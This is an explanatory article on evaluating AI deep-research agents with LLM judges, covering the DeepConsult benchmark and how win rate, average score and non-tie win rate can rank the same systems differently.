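# Evaluating deep-research reports with LLM judges: win rates, average scores and non-tie win rates

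## Why are deep-research reports graded by language models?

A deep-research agent is an AI system that answers an open question by searching many sources and writing a long, cited report. It breaks the question into parts, searches for material on each, and searches again where something is missing or contradictory. OpenAI added such an agent to ChatGPT in February 2025. In *Introducing deep research* (2025), the company promised a report "at the level of a research analyst", built from hundreds of online sources in 5 to 30 minutes. Google, Anthropic, Moonshot and Alibaba offer similar agents, and research groups keep publishing new designs.

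People who want to know which agent writes better reports usually have another large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, grade each report or choose between two. A model in this role is called an LLM judge. *DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own benchmark (a fixed collection of test questions with a scoring method) with thirteen others for open-ended research tasks, and all fourteen relied on LLM judges. People use these judges, even though they are the same sort of system as the agents being tested, because the two older ways of marking an answer, checking it against a key and giving it to an expert, both have problems when applied to these reports.

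### A question with no answer key

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with answer keys using a request to assess Japan's elderly consumer market from 2020 to 2050. One report estimates total demand, compares three scenarios, and warns that the forecast depends heavily on assumptions about income and spending. Another gives little attention to the total, but divides older people into groups and works out what each might buy, such as home care and deliveries for those living alone, or travel and leisure for active retirees. Both reports answer the request, and they don't contradict each other. An investor sizing up the whole market would probably want the scenarios, while a company deciding what to sell might get more from the consumer groups. A grader using an answer key written from either report would mark down the other for being different.

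Some research questions have a known answer that a few lines of code can check. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) quotes one from an earlier benchmark, which asks for the number of international masters' and grandmasters' accounts that chess.com reported closing in 2024. Such code can't grade a report, because two good reports on the same subject may have hardly a sentence in common. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference answer, fail for the same reason.

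An answer key for a task that covers recent events would also go out of date. One task from Wang and colleagues asks for an academic report for undergraduates on the evolution of artistic styles from ancient civilizations "up to the present", and the evaluator fills in the date on the day of the test. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *DeepResearch Bench* that it is almost impossible to establish a definitive standard answer to a complex research query.

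An answer key can cover parts of a report. For a question about the size of the US market for enterprise AI services, Wang and colleagues wrote a nine-item checklist, and one item is whether the report gives the market size for both 2024 and 2025. Checklists like this help a great deal because they narrow the reader's job, but someone still has to read the report to see whether the figures are there, and a report can meet every item and still contain poor analysis.

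### The price of an expert reader

Anyone who grades deep-research reports has a lot to read. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured the length of reports from two collections in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. In a collection of 640 Chinese and English reports, the median was 9,610 tokens, or roughly 7,000 words of English. In a set of 200 Chinese reports from DeepResearch Bench, the median was almost the same, but a minority of very long reports raised the mean to about 18,000 tokens.

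Du and colleagues recruited more than 70 annotators with master's degrees and relevant expertise to grade deep-research reports. They assigned three to each of 50 questions, and each annotator spent about an hour and a half per question grading four reports, one from each of four agents. The grading took 225 hours in total. Even so, each report got only about 22 minutes, less than the 30 to 60 minutes that Du and colleagues estimate a thorough review takes.

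The 225 hours covered only one round, with four agents and half of the benchmark's questions. Each additional agent or question takes more time, and the evaluation must be repeated whenever a developer changes an agent and wants to know if the change helped. Wu and colleagues collected 360 reports from nine agents. At half an hour per report, a single expert would need 180 hours to read them all once, more than a month of full-time work. In their study, people compared 80 of the 1,440 possible pairs of reports, and an LLM judge covered the full set.

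Finding available experts to grade reports is a bigger problem than paying them. Chen and colleagues spent about $2,260 on expert annotation of their 640 reports, or some $3.50 per report, while Du and colleagues reported an average cost of $0.13 per query for their chosen judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A well-funded laboratory could afford $3.50 per report, but no laboratory can easily find several dozen qualified readers who are free this week and again next week. Machine grading also costs money at scale. Wu and colleagues recorded 688 million tokens of judging and fact-checking for their nine agents.

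Experts still do the work that is needed only once, such as writing the grading criteria. Zhong and colleagues had 26 domain experts, including physicians, attorneys and financial analysts, develop criteria, and a first draft for a single task usually took 45 to 60 minutes. Wang and colleagues put more than 1,500 hours of human labour into their 100 questions and the checklists for them. The LLM judge then does the repetitive work of checking each new report against what the experts wrote.

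### What the judge receives and returns

The method dates from 2023, when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested whether a strong model could replace people in grading chatbots (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*). They collected expert votes on answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and public votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put the same question to two anonymous chatbots and pick the better reply. The choices made by OpenAI's GPT-4 matched the human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

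Chen and colleagues counted an average of 194 tokens per chatbot answer in MT-Bench. A typical deep-research report is about fifty times as long, so the 2023 result justifies trying the method on reports but gives little reason to trust it there.

The judge receives a prompt with the original question, one or more reports, and instructions on what kind of verdict to return. The evaluator may add grading criteria or background material. The judge usually replies with a short explanation followed by the verdict in a fixed format, so that a program can extract and count the verdicts.

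*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) includes a prompt of this kind in full. The prompt gives the judge the user's question and two answers, labelled A and B, and tells it to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge must ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants. It must give a brief explanation and end with one letter, with no option for a tie.

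The prompt also doesn't provide a way to look anything up. It lists accuracy among the qualities to weigh but doesn't include the pages that the reports cite. A judge without web access can only compare a claim with what it learned in training and with the rival report. Some evaluators therefore add a separate check. Du and colleagues, for instance, retrieve each cited page and have a model decide whether the page supports the statement. Where a paper mentions no such step, a verdict on "accuracy" mostly reflects how accurate the report looks.

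### Choosing a winner or grading one report

LLM judges work in two basic formats. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two reports on the same question and picks the better one or, if the prompt allows it, declares a tie. For the question about Japan, the output might look like this (the example is invented):

> Both reports cover the period up to 2050. Report A offers three demand scenarios and states the assumptions behind each. Report B describes the consumer groups in more detail but doesn't estimate their size. Report A is better.

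In independent grading, the judge sees a single report and a set of criteria, with no rival in view. Zhong and colleagues use an average of 39 criteria per task, and for each one the judge returns MET or UNMET with a short justification. An invented output in that style:

> The report meets the criterion of stating how many people over 65 the forecast assumes for 2050, because its second section gives a figure and cites the source. It does not meet the criterion of explaining how spending per person may change, because it holds spending constant and gives no reason.

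Grading formats vary. Wu and colleagues have the judge rate each criterion from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues have the judge score factual and logical consistency by looking for contradictions and deducting points for each one.

Independent grading gives developers a list of faults they can act on and lets them add a new agent to the comparison without rerunning the old ones. But it can be too lenient. Du and colleagues found in early experiments that judges gave uniformly high scores to reports they read in isolation, which hid real differences between them. Wang and colleagues asked for one overall rating, on a scale such as 0 to 10, and found that it matched human judgments less than 60% of the time. After an initial favourable assessment, the judge rarely examined the text in detail. Small, concrete criteria are partly a remedy for this.

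Another remedy is to have the judge compare two reports and choose the better one, although it can avoid choosing if ties are allowed. This preference is only relative, so a bad report can still win against a worse one. As Wu and colleagues point out, a preference does not establish that either report meets the essential requirements of the task. Comparing every pair of agents also takes many more judgments as agents are added. Nine agents make 36 possible pairs for every question, and twenty make 190.

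### The vocabulary of a comparison

Many evaluators reduce the number of comparisons by comparing every agent's report on a question with the same reference report. Nine agents then need nine comparisons per question, instead of the 36 needed to compare every pair. A reference report isn't guaranteed to be correct, although "reference" often means a correct answer elsewhere in machine learning. In DeepConsult, a set of 102 business questions that several papers use, OpenAI's agent wrote the reference reports.

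A dimension is one aspect of quality that the judge assesses separately. *FS-Researcher* (2026), which presents an agent that keeps its notes in a file system, reports results on four: instruction following, comprehensiveness, completeness and writing quality. Du and colleagues also use four, but theirs are comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following and readability, so comparing two papers requires checking which dimensions each one uses. Separate dimensions matter because agents are good at different things. On Wu and colleagues' scale of 0 to 100, Moonshot's Kimi agent scored about 8 points higher than Meituan's LongCat on readability but about 12 points lower on reasoning.

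A trial is one call to the judge on one pair of reports. A pair may get several trials, because the judge doesn't always return the same verdict, especially when the order of the two reports in the prompt changes. The search company You.com introduced DeepConsult in *Benchmarking ARI*, where it ran six trials on each of the 102 pairs, or 612 in all.

The evaluator then reduces the trials on a pair to one outcome for the tested system. The outcome is a win if the system's report beat the reference report, a loss if the reference report won, and a tie if neither won. A tie can arise because the judge declares the reports equal or because its verdicts differ between trials. Zheng and colleagues, for example, recorded a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order of the answers.

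A full evaluation produces many wins, ties and losses on each dimension, often with a numerical score for each. *VeriTrace* (2026), which presents another research agent, summarizes these results with the same three figures as FS-Researcher. The win rate is the share of all comparisons, including ties, that the tested system wins. The average score is the mean of the 0-10 scores that the system's reports receive relative to the reference reports, where 5 means a tie. The non-tie win rate is the share of wins after ties are excluded.

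## How does DeepConsult turn verdicts into a win rate and a 0-10 score?

You.com released DeepConsult, a set of business questions, in May 2025 alongside a new version of ARI, its deep-research agent. ARI had beaten OpenAI's agent on these questions. The company promised developers the kind of query "you'd actually see in real-world business problems", as The Letter Two's *You.com Launches ARI Enterprise, an AI Research Agent for Financial Analysts* (2025) reported. Research groups have since kept the questions and the opponent but calculate the win rate differently, so a win rate in a recent paper measures something slightly different from You.com's original figure.

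### You.com's protocol

You.com says in a footnote to *Benchmarking ARI* that it generated 500 queries based on real users' requests about consulting, investing and research. Its staff then picked 102 at random to edit and review, though the footnote doesn't specify how heavily they edited them. The subjects include company analysis, strategic planning, mergers and acquisitions, market research and risk assessment. *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) also lists financial modelling and technology trends.

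You.com then gave both agents each query and asked o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to choose between the two reports. A judge may favour a report for its position, so OpenAI's report was shown first in three of the six trials on each pair and ARI's was shown first in the other three. If o3-mini had always chosen the first report, the vote would have been tied at three each.

ARI won a query when o3-mini preferred its report in at least four of the six trials. You.com doesn't say what counted as a loss. Presumably ARI lost when o3-mini preferred OpenAI's report in at least four trials, which would make a three-three split a tie. Other splits could also be ties if o3-mini was allowed to call a single trial even.

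Repeating the comparison makes the verdict on each pair more stable but doesn't add new reports. All six trials compare the same two reports, so the 612 calls to the judge yield only 102 outcomes. If ARI's report on some query was unusually poor, o3-mini judged that same report all six times.

### The launch result

By this count, ARI won 76% of the queries, OpenAI's agent won 14%, and the other 10% were ties. With 102 queries, the only whole numbers that round to those percentages are 78 wins, 14 losses and 10 ties. Leaving out the 10% of ties gives a non-tie win rate of 76/90, or about 0.84. You.com advertised this result as beating OpenAI's agent five to one.

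You.com, which announced the result, also wrote the queries, selected the 102 used in the test, and chose the opponent, the judge and the threshold for a win. VentureBeat called the 76% a "bold claim" and pointed out that You.com had created the benchmark itself. This doesn't mean that You.com rigged the test. It had the judge compare each pair of reports in both orders, published its queries and methods, and used a competitor's model as the judge, which it advertised in the headline.

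Using an OpenAI judge addresses the concern that You.com chose a model biased toward its own product, but the choice of queries could still favor ARI. You.com based them on "real user queries" but doesn't specify whose users. If they were You.com's own customers, ARI's developers had probably spent months improving the agent on this kind of request, while OpenAI's developers had not.

You.com also reported that ARI scored 80% on FRAMES, a benchmark that outside researchers at Harvard, Google DeepMind and Meta developed to test fact retrieval and reasoning. But FRAMES consists of factual questions, so a high score can't confirm that ARI writes better long reports.

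A better check would be for other groups to run ARI on DeepConsult and publish the results. The groups that adopted the benchmark mostly wanted to test their own agents, and the DeepConsult tables in *FS-Researcher* and *VeriTrace* don't include ARI. The 76% is still You.com's measurement of its own product.

### Four verdicts per query

An early paper to use DeepConsult, Alibaba's *WebWeaver* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025), tests an agent that revises its outline as it searches. It reports a win rate, tie rate, loss rate and average score for each system. *AgentDisCo* (2026), which presents another research agent, reports the same four measures and treats the three rates as the main result, with the score as a supplement.

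You.com originally reported one outcome per query. In the later version, the judge compares the two reports separately on instruction following, comprehensiveness, completeness and writing quality, so each query produces four outcomes and a report can win on some dimensions and lose on others. *FS-Researcher* traces these dimensions to Google's Gemini Deep Research.

*FS-Researcher* and *VeriTrace* name comprehensiveness and completeness without defining them. Comprehensiveness probably concerns how many relevant topics a report covers, and completeness how fully it treats them. Judges seem to distinguish the two, since the *FS-Researcher* agent, with GPT-5 as its underlying model, lost 13.79% of comparisons on comprehensiveness and none on completeness.

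The results for the agent in *VeriTrace* show how the four dimensions make up the overall figures:

| Dimension | Win % | Tie % | Loss % | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 73.5 | 15.7 | 10.8 | 6.00 |
| Comprehensiveness | 90.2 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 7.31 |
| Completeness | 98.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 8.62 |
| Writing quality | 62.8 | 13.7 | 23.5 | 5.85 |
| Overall | 81.1 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 6.94 |

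The overall row is the plain average of the four rows above it. Each dimension has 102 outcomes, one per query, so the overall row covers 408 outcomes. The agent won 331 of them, or 81.1%.

The table doesn't show what share of queries the agent won against OpenAI, because the 81.1% combines verdicts on four dimensions. An agent could reach 75% by winning three dimensions on every query and losing the fourth every time, or by winning all four on three quarters of the queries and losing all four on the rest. ARI's 76% at launch was a share of queries, so it isn't directly comparable with the 81.1%. The two figures also come from different judges.

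Averaging the dimensions also gives each one a quarter of the weight, regardless of which matter most to readers of business reports. Comprehensiveness and completeness both reward coverage, and together they make up half of the overall result.

The effect is clear in the results for the *FS-Researcher* agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It won every comparison on instruction following, comprehensiveness and completeness, but on writing quality it won only 20% and lost 38.33%. Its overall win rate was still 80%, the highest in the comparison. Its developers attribute the poor writing result to the judge penalizing a style heavy with technical terms and citations. You.com had promoted ARI partly on its citations, which averaged over 117 more per report than those of OpenAI's agent. With a single verdict per query, we can't tell whether those citations made ARI's reports more convincing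 or just harder to read.

### From a preference to a number

The last column of the table gives the comparative score, from 0 to 10, where 5 is a tie. A 6 therefore means the report did slightly better than the reference report, not that its quality is six out of ten.

You.com's launch post doesn't mention a 0-10 score. *WebWeaver*, *FS-Researcher* and *VeriTrace* describe the benchmark but don't explain how a preference becomes a particular score, such as a 6 rather than an 8, or whether the judge rates the strength of its preference directly. The conversion rule is presumably in the evaluation code that You.com released with the queries, in the ydc-deep-research-evals repository.

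DeepConsult's 0-10 score must reflect something like the margin of victory as well as which report won. In *FS-Researcher*, the Claude version won every comparison on three dimensions, with average scores of 8.56, 9.71 and 9.91. These averages would have been identical if every win earned the same number of points.

The GPT-5 version shows roughly how large that margin can be. On completeness, it won 75.86% of comparisons, tied the rest and averaged 8.01. If each tie scored exactly 5, the wins averaged about 9.0.

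The final score also depends on how the code combines the scores from several trials. Suppose the judge prefers the new report in four trials, each scored 7, and the reference report in the other two, each scored 3. Under You.com's rule, this is a win. The average of all six scores is about 5.7, barely above a tie, while the average of the four winning trials is 7. Either method is reasonable, and the papers don't specify which.

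The number of trials is also uncertain. You.com used six at launch, but that may not be the default in the released code. *FS-Researcher* describes the six-trial procedure and says its own scores are averages over three test runs. *VeriTrace* cites the DeepConsult protocol without giving a number of trials. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026), in which the AgentCPM Team tested a small research agent that can run on a user's own computer, also refers only to the standard protocol.

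Readers can sometimes work out the number of outcomes from the percentages. *AgentCPM-Report* gives 57.60% wins, 13.73% ties and 28.68% losses for the final version of its agent. These figures match 235 wins, 56 ties and 117 losses out of 408 outcomes, and 408 is 102 queries times four dimensions. The team evidently counted one final outcome per query and dimension, however many trials went into each.

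By the same arithmetic, the results for the GPT-5 version in *FS-Researcher* fit a sample of 29 queries much better than the full set of 102. All of its win, tie and loss rates on the separate dimensions are multiples of 1/29. For example, its 79.31% win rate on instruction following equals 23 out of 29, whereas 81 out of 102 would be 79.41%. But the paper mentions sampling only for the Claude version, which its developers ran on 20 queries to save money.

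### One query from start to finish

Suppose a research group asks a new agent whether a mid-sized German manufacturer of heat pumps should enter the Polish market within three years. The agent searches the web and writes a report. The benchmark includes OpenAI's reports, so the group doesn't need to run OpenAI's agent. The group puts the question, OpenAI's stored report and the new report in one record and sends it to the judge.

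In the first trial OpenAI's report is Report A and the new one is Report B. The judge's output on comprehensiveness might look like this (also invented):

> Both reports cover demand, subsidies and the main competitors. Report B is better because it also examines the shortage of trained installers, which could limit sales.

Assume the group follows You.com's launch procedure. The new agent's report starts as Report B, and the judge picks B, B and A in the first three trials. The program then swaps the reports, and the judge picks A, A and B. A and B each get three votes, but the program has to translate each letter back into the agent behind it. That gives the new agent four votes and OpenAI's agent two, so the new agent wins on comprehensiveness.

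The judge assesses the other dimensions in the same way. If four votes for OpenAI's report count as a loss, the results for this query might be as follows. The scores are made up because the papers don't give the formula.

| Dimension | Trials favouring the new agent | Outcome | Comparative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 3 of 6 | Tie | 5.0 |
| Comprehensiveness | 4 of 6 | Win | 6.0 |
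| Completeness | 6 of 6 | Win | 8.5 |
| Writing quality | 2 of 6 | Loss | 4.0 |

The close win on comprehensiveness and the unanimous win on completeness now count equally toward the win rate, and only the scores still reflect the difference.

The group adds these results to those from the other 101 queries. Each query makes up 1/102 of a dimension's total, so the win on completeness raises that dimension's win rate by about one percentage point compared with a loss or a tie.

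The query contributes two wins, one tie and one loss to the 408 outcomes in the overall row. If the other queries contributed 253 wins, 50 ties and 101 losses, the totals would be 255, 51 and 102, and the published row would show 62.5% wins, 12.5% ties and 25.0% losses. The average score in that row is the mean of all 408 scores, including this query's four, which average about 5.9.

### Why OpenAI's agent has a win rate of zero

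Li and colleagues list OpenAI's agent with 0% wins, 100% ties, 0% losses and an average score of 5.00. The tables in *FS-Researcher* and *AgentCPM-Report* contain the same row. A reader who looks only at the win column might conclude that OpenAI's agent never wrote the better report.

The row is there because OpenAI's agent wrote the reference reports. The row compares each stored report with itself, so every comparison is a tie. The researchers almost certainly filled it in by definition, without calling the judge, since a real run would probably have produced at least a few wins and losses. Running OpenAI's agent again on the same queries would also break the tie, because the new reports would differ from the stored ones.

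So the row marks the level of the reference reports and doesn't measure how often OpenAI's agent wins. When You.com compared that agent with ARI, it won 14% of the queries. Sorting the table by win rate would put OpenAI's agent last, below WebShaper-32B, an open model that Li and colleagues list with 3.25% wins, 93.00% losses and an average score of 1.63. For ByteDance's Doubao agent, in the same table, a judge did compare the texts, and the agent was roughly equal to the reference reports, with 29.95% wins, 40.35% ties, 29.70% losses and an average score of 5.42.

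## When do the three metrics disagree?

Win rate, average score and non-tie win rate often put systems in the same order. *VeriTrace* compares its own agent on DeepConsult with three others, all four running on the same underlying model, Qwen3.5-27B. The overall results give one ranking, whichever column the reader picks:

| Agent | Win rate | Average score | Non-tie win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrace | 81.1% | 6.94 | 0.887 |
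| WebWeaver | 75.2% | 6.81 | 0.859 |
| FS-Researcher | 72.8% | 6.49 | 0.797 |
| Enterprise-DR | 64.7% | 6.11 | 0.769 |

(Enterprise-DR is an open-source agent that changes its search plan when it notices gaps in what it has found.)

The three metrics disagree when one system ties more often than another or wins by larger margins. Both differences appear in this comparison when we look at each dimension separately, and in the table that Li and colleagues published for WebWeaver.

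### Four ways to count

Let *w*, *t* and *l* be the shares of comparisons that a system wins, ties and loses, so that *w* + *t* + *l* = 1. The invented heat-pump evaluation ended with 255 wins, 51 ties and 102 losses, which makes *w* = 0.625, *t* = 0.125 and *l* = 0.25. Researchers combine the shares in four ways:

| Metric | Formula | Heat-pump example | Value when wins equal losses |
|---|---|---|---|
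| Win rate | *w* | 62.5% | (1 − *t*)/2 |
| Non-tie win rate | *w*/(*w* + *l*) | 0.714 | 0.5 |
| Half-credit win rate | *w* + *t*/2 | 68.8% | 50% |
| Win margin | *w* − *l* | 37.5 points | 0 |

The plain win rate differs from the other two metrics in the last column because the win rate that means "as good as the reference report" depends on the number of ties. In the table from Li and colleagues, ByteDance's Doubao agent won 30% of its comparisons and lost about as many, so it was roughly on par with the reference reports. Without ties, a 30% win rate would mean that it lost more than twice as often as it won.

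The half-credit win rate and the win margin always rank systems identically, because *t* = 1 − *w* − *l* makes the half-credit win rate equal to (1 + *w* − *l*)/2, which is the win margin on a different scale. The non-tie win rate equals 1/2 + (*w* − *l*)/(2(1 − *t*)), which divides the win margin by the share of comparisons that had a winner. For a system with more wins than losses, many ties therefore make the non-tie win rate higher relative to the half-credit one. You.com's "five to one" in *Benchmarking ARI* is the non-tie win rate expressed as the odds *w*/*l*.

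If there are no ties, all four give the same ranking, and if ties are rare, the choice between them hardly matters. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), a paper on AI agents that come up with research ideas, uses the plain win rate, which counts a tie as a win for neither side but keeps it in the denominator. Only 4 of 168 pairs of agents tied on one of its benchmarks and 6 of 189 on the other, so another formula would barely have changed the results. On DeepConsult, by contrast, ties can make up 30% or 40% of a system's comparisons.

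One way to deal with this is to report several win rates. *OpenING* (2024), a benchmark for answers that mix text and images, reports the non-tie win rate (ties left out), the plain win rate (ties counted as zero) and the half-credit win rate (ties counted as 0.5).

The term "net win rate" can refer to two different metrics. *FS-Researcher* defines its "Net Winrate" column as *w*/(*w* + *l*). *VeriTrace* uses the same formula under the abbreviation NWR, but the "net win rate" it reports from a small test with human readers is *w* − *l*. One of those readers recorded 29 wins, 50 ties and 1 loss for the VeriTrace agent against WebWeaver, which the paper reports as a net win rate of +35%. Under the definition in *FS-Researcher*, it would be 0.97. Both figures are correct, but a reader comparing them would think they came from different results. It is safest to recalculate the number from the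 wins and losses before comparing it with others.

### Fewer ties, more wins and more losses

Li and colleagues tested their WebWeaver agent with several underlying models and compared it with commercial agents, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge. Four rows of their DeepConsult table are enough to produce several different rankings. The last three columns follow from the published rates:

| System | Win % | Tie % | Loss % | Average score | Non-tie win rate | Half-credit % | Win margin |
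|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research | 61.27 | 31.13 | 7.60 | 6.70 | 0.890 | 76.8 | 53.7 |
| WebWeaver, Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.86 | 10.47 | 22.67 | 6.96 | 0.747 | 72.1 | 44.2 |
| WebWeaver, gpt-oss-120b | 65.31 | 11.22 | 23.47 | 6.64 | 0.736 | 70.9 | 41.8 |
| WebWeaver, Qwen3-235B | 54.74 | 28.61 | 16.67 | 6.47 | 0.767 | 69.0 | 38.1 |

WebWeaver with Claude beats Google's agent on win rate and average score, and Li and colleagues speak of "clear superiority". But Google's agent leads on the other three measures, and it lost to OpenAI's in only about one comparison in 13, while WebWeaver lost in more than one in five. Google's agent is therefore the better choice for someone who wants a report that is seldom worse than OpenAI's.

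The reversal comes from how each metric responds when some of a system's ties turn into wins and losses. The win rate rises if at least one of those ties becomes a win. The half-credit win rate rises only if more than half of them do. The non-tie win rate rises only if the share that become wins exceeds the system's current non-tie win rate, which is above half for a good system.

Per 100 comparisons, WebWeaver with Claude had 20.7 fewer ties than Google's agent, 5.6 more wins and 15.1 more losses. Wins therefore made up only 27% of the difference in ties, which is enough to raise the win rate but well below 50%, and even further below 89%.

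The version with gpt-oss-120b leads Google's agent only on win rate. Among the three WebWeaver versions, the one with Qwen3-235B has the lowest win rate, more than ten points behind the others, but the highest non-tie win rate. A developer choosing a model for this agent could therefore make a different choice depending on which of the two metrics they used.

These rows may not cover the same queries. The percentages for Google's agent are consistent with the full total of 408 outcomes, while those for WebWeaver with Claude are consistent only with a total of 172 or 344. Some of the gap between the two systems could therefore come from differences in their queries, but this wouldn't change the arithmetic of the reversal.

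A milder case appears in the results from *VeriTrace* for comprehensiveness, where the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The published percentages fit the full 102 queries for every agent, so they can be turned back into counts:

| Agent | Wins | Ties | Losses | Average score | Non-tie win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise-DR | 73 | 14 | 15 | 6.56 | 0.829 |
| FS-Researcher | 79 | 4 | 19 | 6.78 | 0.806 |
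| WebWeaver | 92 | 6 | 4 | 7.76 | 0.958 |
| VeriTrace | 92 | 6 | 4 | 7.31 | 0.958 |

FS-Researcher is ahead of Enterprise-DR by win rate but behind it by non-tie win rate. It had ten fewer ties, six more wins and four more losses. Six out of ten is more than half, so its half-credit win rate is slightly higher, at 79.4% compared with 78.4%. Its non-tie win rate is lower because six out of ten is below Enterprise-DR's non-tie win rate of 83%. Non-tie win rate is the only measure on which Enterprise-DR leads, whereas Google's agent also led on half-credit win rate and win margin. The gaps are small enough to be chance on 102 queries, but a paper that reported only win rate or only non-tie win rate would still rank one agent above the other.

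### How much a win is worth

None of these counts depends on how clearly a report won. The average score does. Suppose that every tie scores exactly 5, that a system's wins average *a* points above 5, and that its losses average *b* points below 5. The wins then contribute *w*(5 + *a*) to the average, the ties contribute 5*t* and the losses contribute *l*(5 − *b*). The three shares add up to 1, so the fives add up to 5, and what remains is

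average score = 5 + *w* × *a* − *l* × *b*

A system can raise its average score without winning more comparisons if it wins by larger margins or loses by smaller ones. The DeepConsult tables give the win and loss rates, *w* and *l*, but not the margins, *a* and *b*. Neither margin can exceed 5 on a 0-10 scale, though, and this is often enough to work out roughly what happened.

*VeriTrace* reports that Enterprise-DR won 53.9% of its comparisons on instruction following and lost 25.5%, which gives a non-tie win rate of 0.679. But its average score was 4.89, slightly worse than a tie. Putting these numbers into the formula gives *b* ≈ 0.43 + 2.1*a*, so its losses must have been more than twice as large as its wins on average. If the wins averaged one point, the losses averaged about two and a half. Because *b* can't exceed 5, the wins can't have averaged more than about 2.2 points.

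Enterprise-DR was usually slightly better than the reference reports at following instructions, but when it was worse, it was much worse. If a heavy loss on this dimension means the report skipped part of the question, a business user would probably care more about those 26 failures than about 55 slight improvements, and the score of 4.89 would be the better guide. The win rate would be the better guide if the judge gives extreme scores for trivial reasons.

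*FS-Researcher* shows the opposite pattern. Its agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost almost twice as many writing-quality comparisons against OpenAI as it won, yet its average score was 5.16. By the same calculation, its average winning margin was at least twice its average losing margin, which was small, at no more than about 2.2 points.

WebWeaver and the VeriTrace agent are the clearest example. On comprehensiveness, each had 92 wins, 6 ties and 4 losses, so any metric computed from those counts is the same for both. But WebWeaver's average score was 7.76 and the VeriTrace agent's was 7.31. The four losses could account for only about 0.2 points of that 0.45-point gap, even if the VeriTrace agent had scored 0 in all four and WebWeaver just under 5. Most of the gap must come from the wins. If the two agents lost by similar margins, WebWeaver's wins were about half a point larger on average.

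The formula also explains how WebWeaver with Claude scored higher than Google's agent in the table from Li and colleagues while losing three times as often. If both systems lost by the same average margin, WebWeaver must have won by a larger average margin to make up for its additional losses. For instance, if both lost by an average of two points, WebWeaver's wins would average 3.6 points and those of Google's agent 3.0.

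One weak spot in this reasoning is the assumption that a tie scores exactly 5. A three-three split between trials might average 5.5 or 4.5, depending on how the evaluation code combines the scores. If ties average 5 + *c*, the formula gains a term *t* × *c*. This hardly matters for comprehensiveness, where the two best agents tied only 6 times out of 102, but it matters a great deal for Doubao's agent, which had nearly equal wins and losses but an average of 5.42. Either its wins were on average about 1.4 points further from 5 than its losses, or its ties, 40% of the total, averaged just over 6, but the published figures don't show which.

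An average score treats the step from 5 to 7 as equal to the step from 7 to 9, but readers may not value the two equally, and a judge may not use the scale that evenly. Win rates don't depend on this assumption, which is a good reason to keep them even though they discard information.

### Averaging dimensions or pooling outcomes

One can calculate the overall non-tie win rate either by averaging the rates for the four dimensions or by pooling the wins and losses from all four. The VeriTrace agent's non-tie win rates on the four dimensions are 0.872, 0.958, 0.990 and 0.727, which average 0.887, the figure that *VeriTrace* reports. Pooling gives 331 wins and 40 losses, for a rate of 331/371, or 0.892.

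For the plain win rate, averaging across dimensions gives the same result as pooling all comparisons, because every dimension has the same denominator. The non-tie win rate excludes ties, so its denominators differ between dimensions. The VeriTrace agent had 101 decided comparisons on completeness and 88 on writing quality. Pooling therefore gives completeness, its best dimension, slightly more weight than writing quality, its worst. Averaging gives each of the four dimensions equal weight, however few decided comparisons it has.

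A difference of 0.005 is harmless, and pooling would not change the ranking of the four agents. But the gap grows when a system ties often on its weak dimension. The Claude version in *FS-Researcher* won every comparison on three dimensions. On writing quality, it tied 41.67% of comparisons and had a non-tie win rate of 0.343. Pooling therefore reduces the weight of writing quality from 25% to about 16%. The pooled non-tie win rate is 0.893, while the average across the four dimensions is 0.836.

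*FS-Researcher* reports an overall non-tie win rate of 0.893 for the Claude version, which pools the four dimensions, and 0.906 for the GPT-5 version, which averages them (pooling would give 0.904). The two figures appear in the same column of neighbouring tables, although they are calculated differently. The GPT-5 version leads by 0.07 if both are averaged and by 0.01 if both are pooled. The Claude version has the higher win rate (80.00% against 73.28%), half-credit win rate (85.2% against 82.8%) and average score (8.33 against 7.26), though its developers ran it on only 20 queries.

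How the non-tie win rate is calculated also matters when filling in missing columns. If the win rate is *w* and the pooled non-tie win rate is *n*, the loss rate is *w*(1/*n* − 1), and the remaining comparisons are ties. For the VeriTrace agent, the pooled rate of 0.892 gives the correct loss rate of 9.8%, while the published rate of 0.887 would give 10.3%.

### A leader by mean score and a leader by tasks won

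Such reversals also occur when experts, rather than LLM judges, do the grading. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) gave 70 management-consulting tasks to three agents: OpenAI's o3-deep-research, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro deep research and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with web search. Each task included two to four client files, many with planted traps such as inconsistent units or a footnote that contradicts the main text. Former consultants from large firms graded the responses.

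The score for a response runs from 0 to 100. Half of it is the share of yes-or-no checks that the response passes, with about 15 checks per task. The other half is the expert's average rating on five criteria, each rated from 0 to 3. If any criterion gets a 0, the whole response scores 0.

| Agent | Mean score | Tasks with the top score | Responses set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 61.4 | 24.8 | 7 |
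| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.6 | 26.3 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.5 | 18.8 | 29 |

OpenAI's agent has the best mean, and Google's has the best score on the most tasks. The task counts include fractions because agents that tie for first place share the task, which extends the half-credit rule to three systems. Zeros account for much of the disagreement, because a zero lowers a mean sharply but counts the same as a close second place when we count tasks won. Google's agent failed seriously three times as often as OpenAI's, but its other responses scored higher. Without the zeros, Gemini's remaining 49 responses average about 75, and o3's remaining 63 average about 68.

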